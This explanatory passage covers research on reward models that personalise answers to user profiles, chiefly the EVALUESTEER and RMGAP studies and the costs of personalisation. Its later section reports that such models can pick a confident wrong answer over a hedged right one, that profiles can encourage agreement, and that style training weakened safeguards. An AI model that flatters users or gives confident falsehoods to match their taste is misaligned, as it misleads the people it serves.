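A reward model can take a profile of the user's preferences as input, along with the prompt and the answer. If the profile shows, for example, that the user likes short, plain answers, a long answer can score low for that user and high for someone else. Reward models that predict a spread of scores can show that people disagree, but not which of them want short answers.

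*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges follow such profiles. Each profile combined about 200 statements of a person's values, taken from the World Values Survey, with preferences on four aspects of style: length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that differed in values, style or both, and each tested model had to pick the one that suited the profile.

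The best model's accuracy rose from 42% with no profile to about 75% with a full one. When the researchers supplied only the preferences that mattered for the question, accuracy exceeded 99%. This suggests that models have trouble finding the relevant lines in a long profile. But the comparison is biased toward short profiles, because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 got right when given just the relevant preferences.

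Without a profile, most of the models favoured longer answers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured concise ones. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's style, and nothing indicated which mattered more, the models chose the style match an average of 33 percentage points more often. A user could therefore get an answer in their preferred style that recommends something at odds with their values.

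People don't always state their preferences so explicitly. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can infer a style from the request itself. They built 1,097 sets of four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. In a set about the meaning of "armed robbery", a request for a precise legal definition suits a terse, formal answer, while a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop suits a longer, chattier one.

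The highest accuracy among 24 reward models was 70.0% when choosing between two answers (guessing would get 50%) and 49.3% when choosing among four (guessing would get 25%). Rewording the prompt often changed the ranking. The leading trained reward model ranked all four answers in the same order for three versions of a prompt only 58% of the time. A much larger language model that ranked the answers directly was about as accurate, but its order stayed the same only 16% of the time.

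Language models wrote the answers in both tests, as well as the prompts in *RMGAP*, so real requests may be harder or easier to interpret. Neither test involved training a chatbot on the resulting scores. A reward model that picks the wrong style in three out of ten comparisons might still be useful, since a single default style is wrong for everyone with a minority preference.

### What personalisation costs

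Personalising answers may bring only a small benefit, as it did in *PRISM-X*, and it requires the developer to collect and store information about users. Ghate and colleagues argue that a real system would need users' explicit permission and should let them inspect or delete their profiles. They also warn that someone could use the same techniques to push users towards particular political or religious positions.

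Changing one aspect of a chatbot's style can affect its other qualities, as the title of *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) suggests. The paper cites earlier research in which training a model to follow a superficial style weakened its safeguards because format took priority over avoiding harm.

A more basic problem is that people can prefer answers that don't serve them. *EVALUESTEER* treats confidence as a matter of style, so it counts the confident answer as correct for a user who likes confidence. A reward model with a perfect score on this test would choose, for that user, the confident wrong answer about Tanzania's capital over the hedged right one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that profiles can also encourage agreement.

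Letting profiles control length is less risky than letting them control hedging, because a reader can ask for more when an answer is too short but can't see that a hedge is missing. A developer could therefore let profiles control length, layout and warmth while basing hedges on how likely the answer is to be wrong. Someone who always asks for two sentences may still miss a warning that needed a third, so the developer would have to decide what information even short answers must include.
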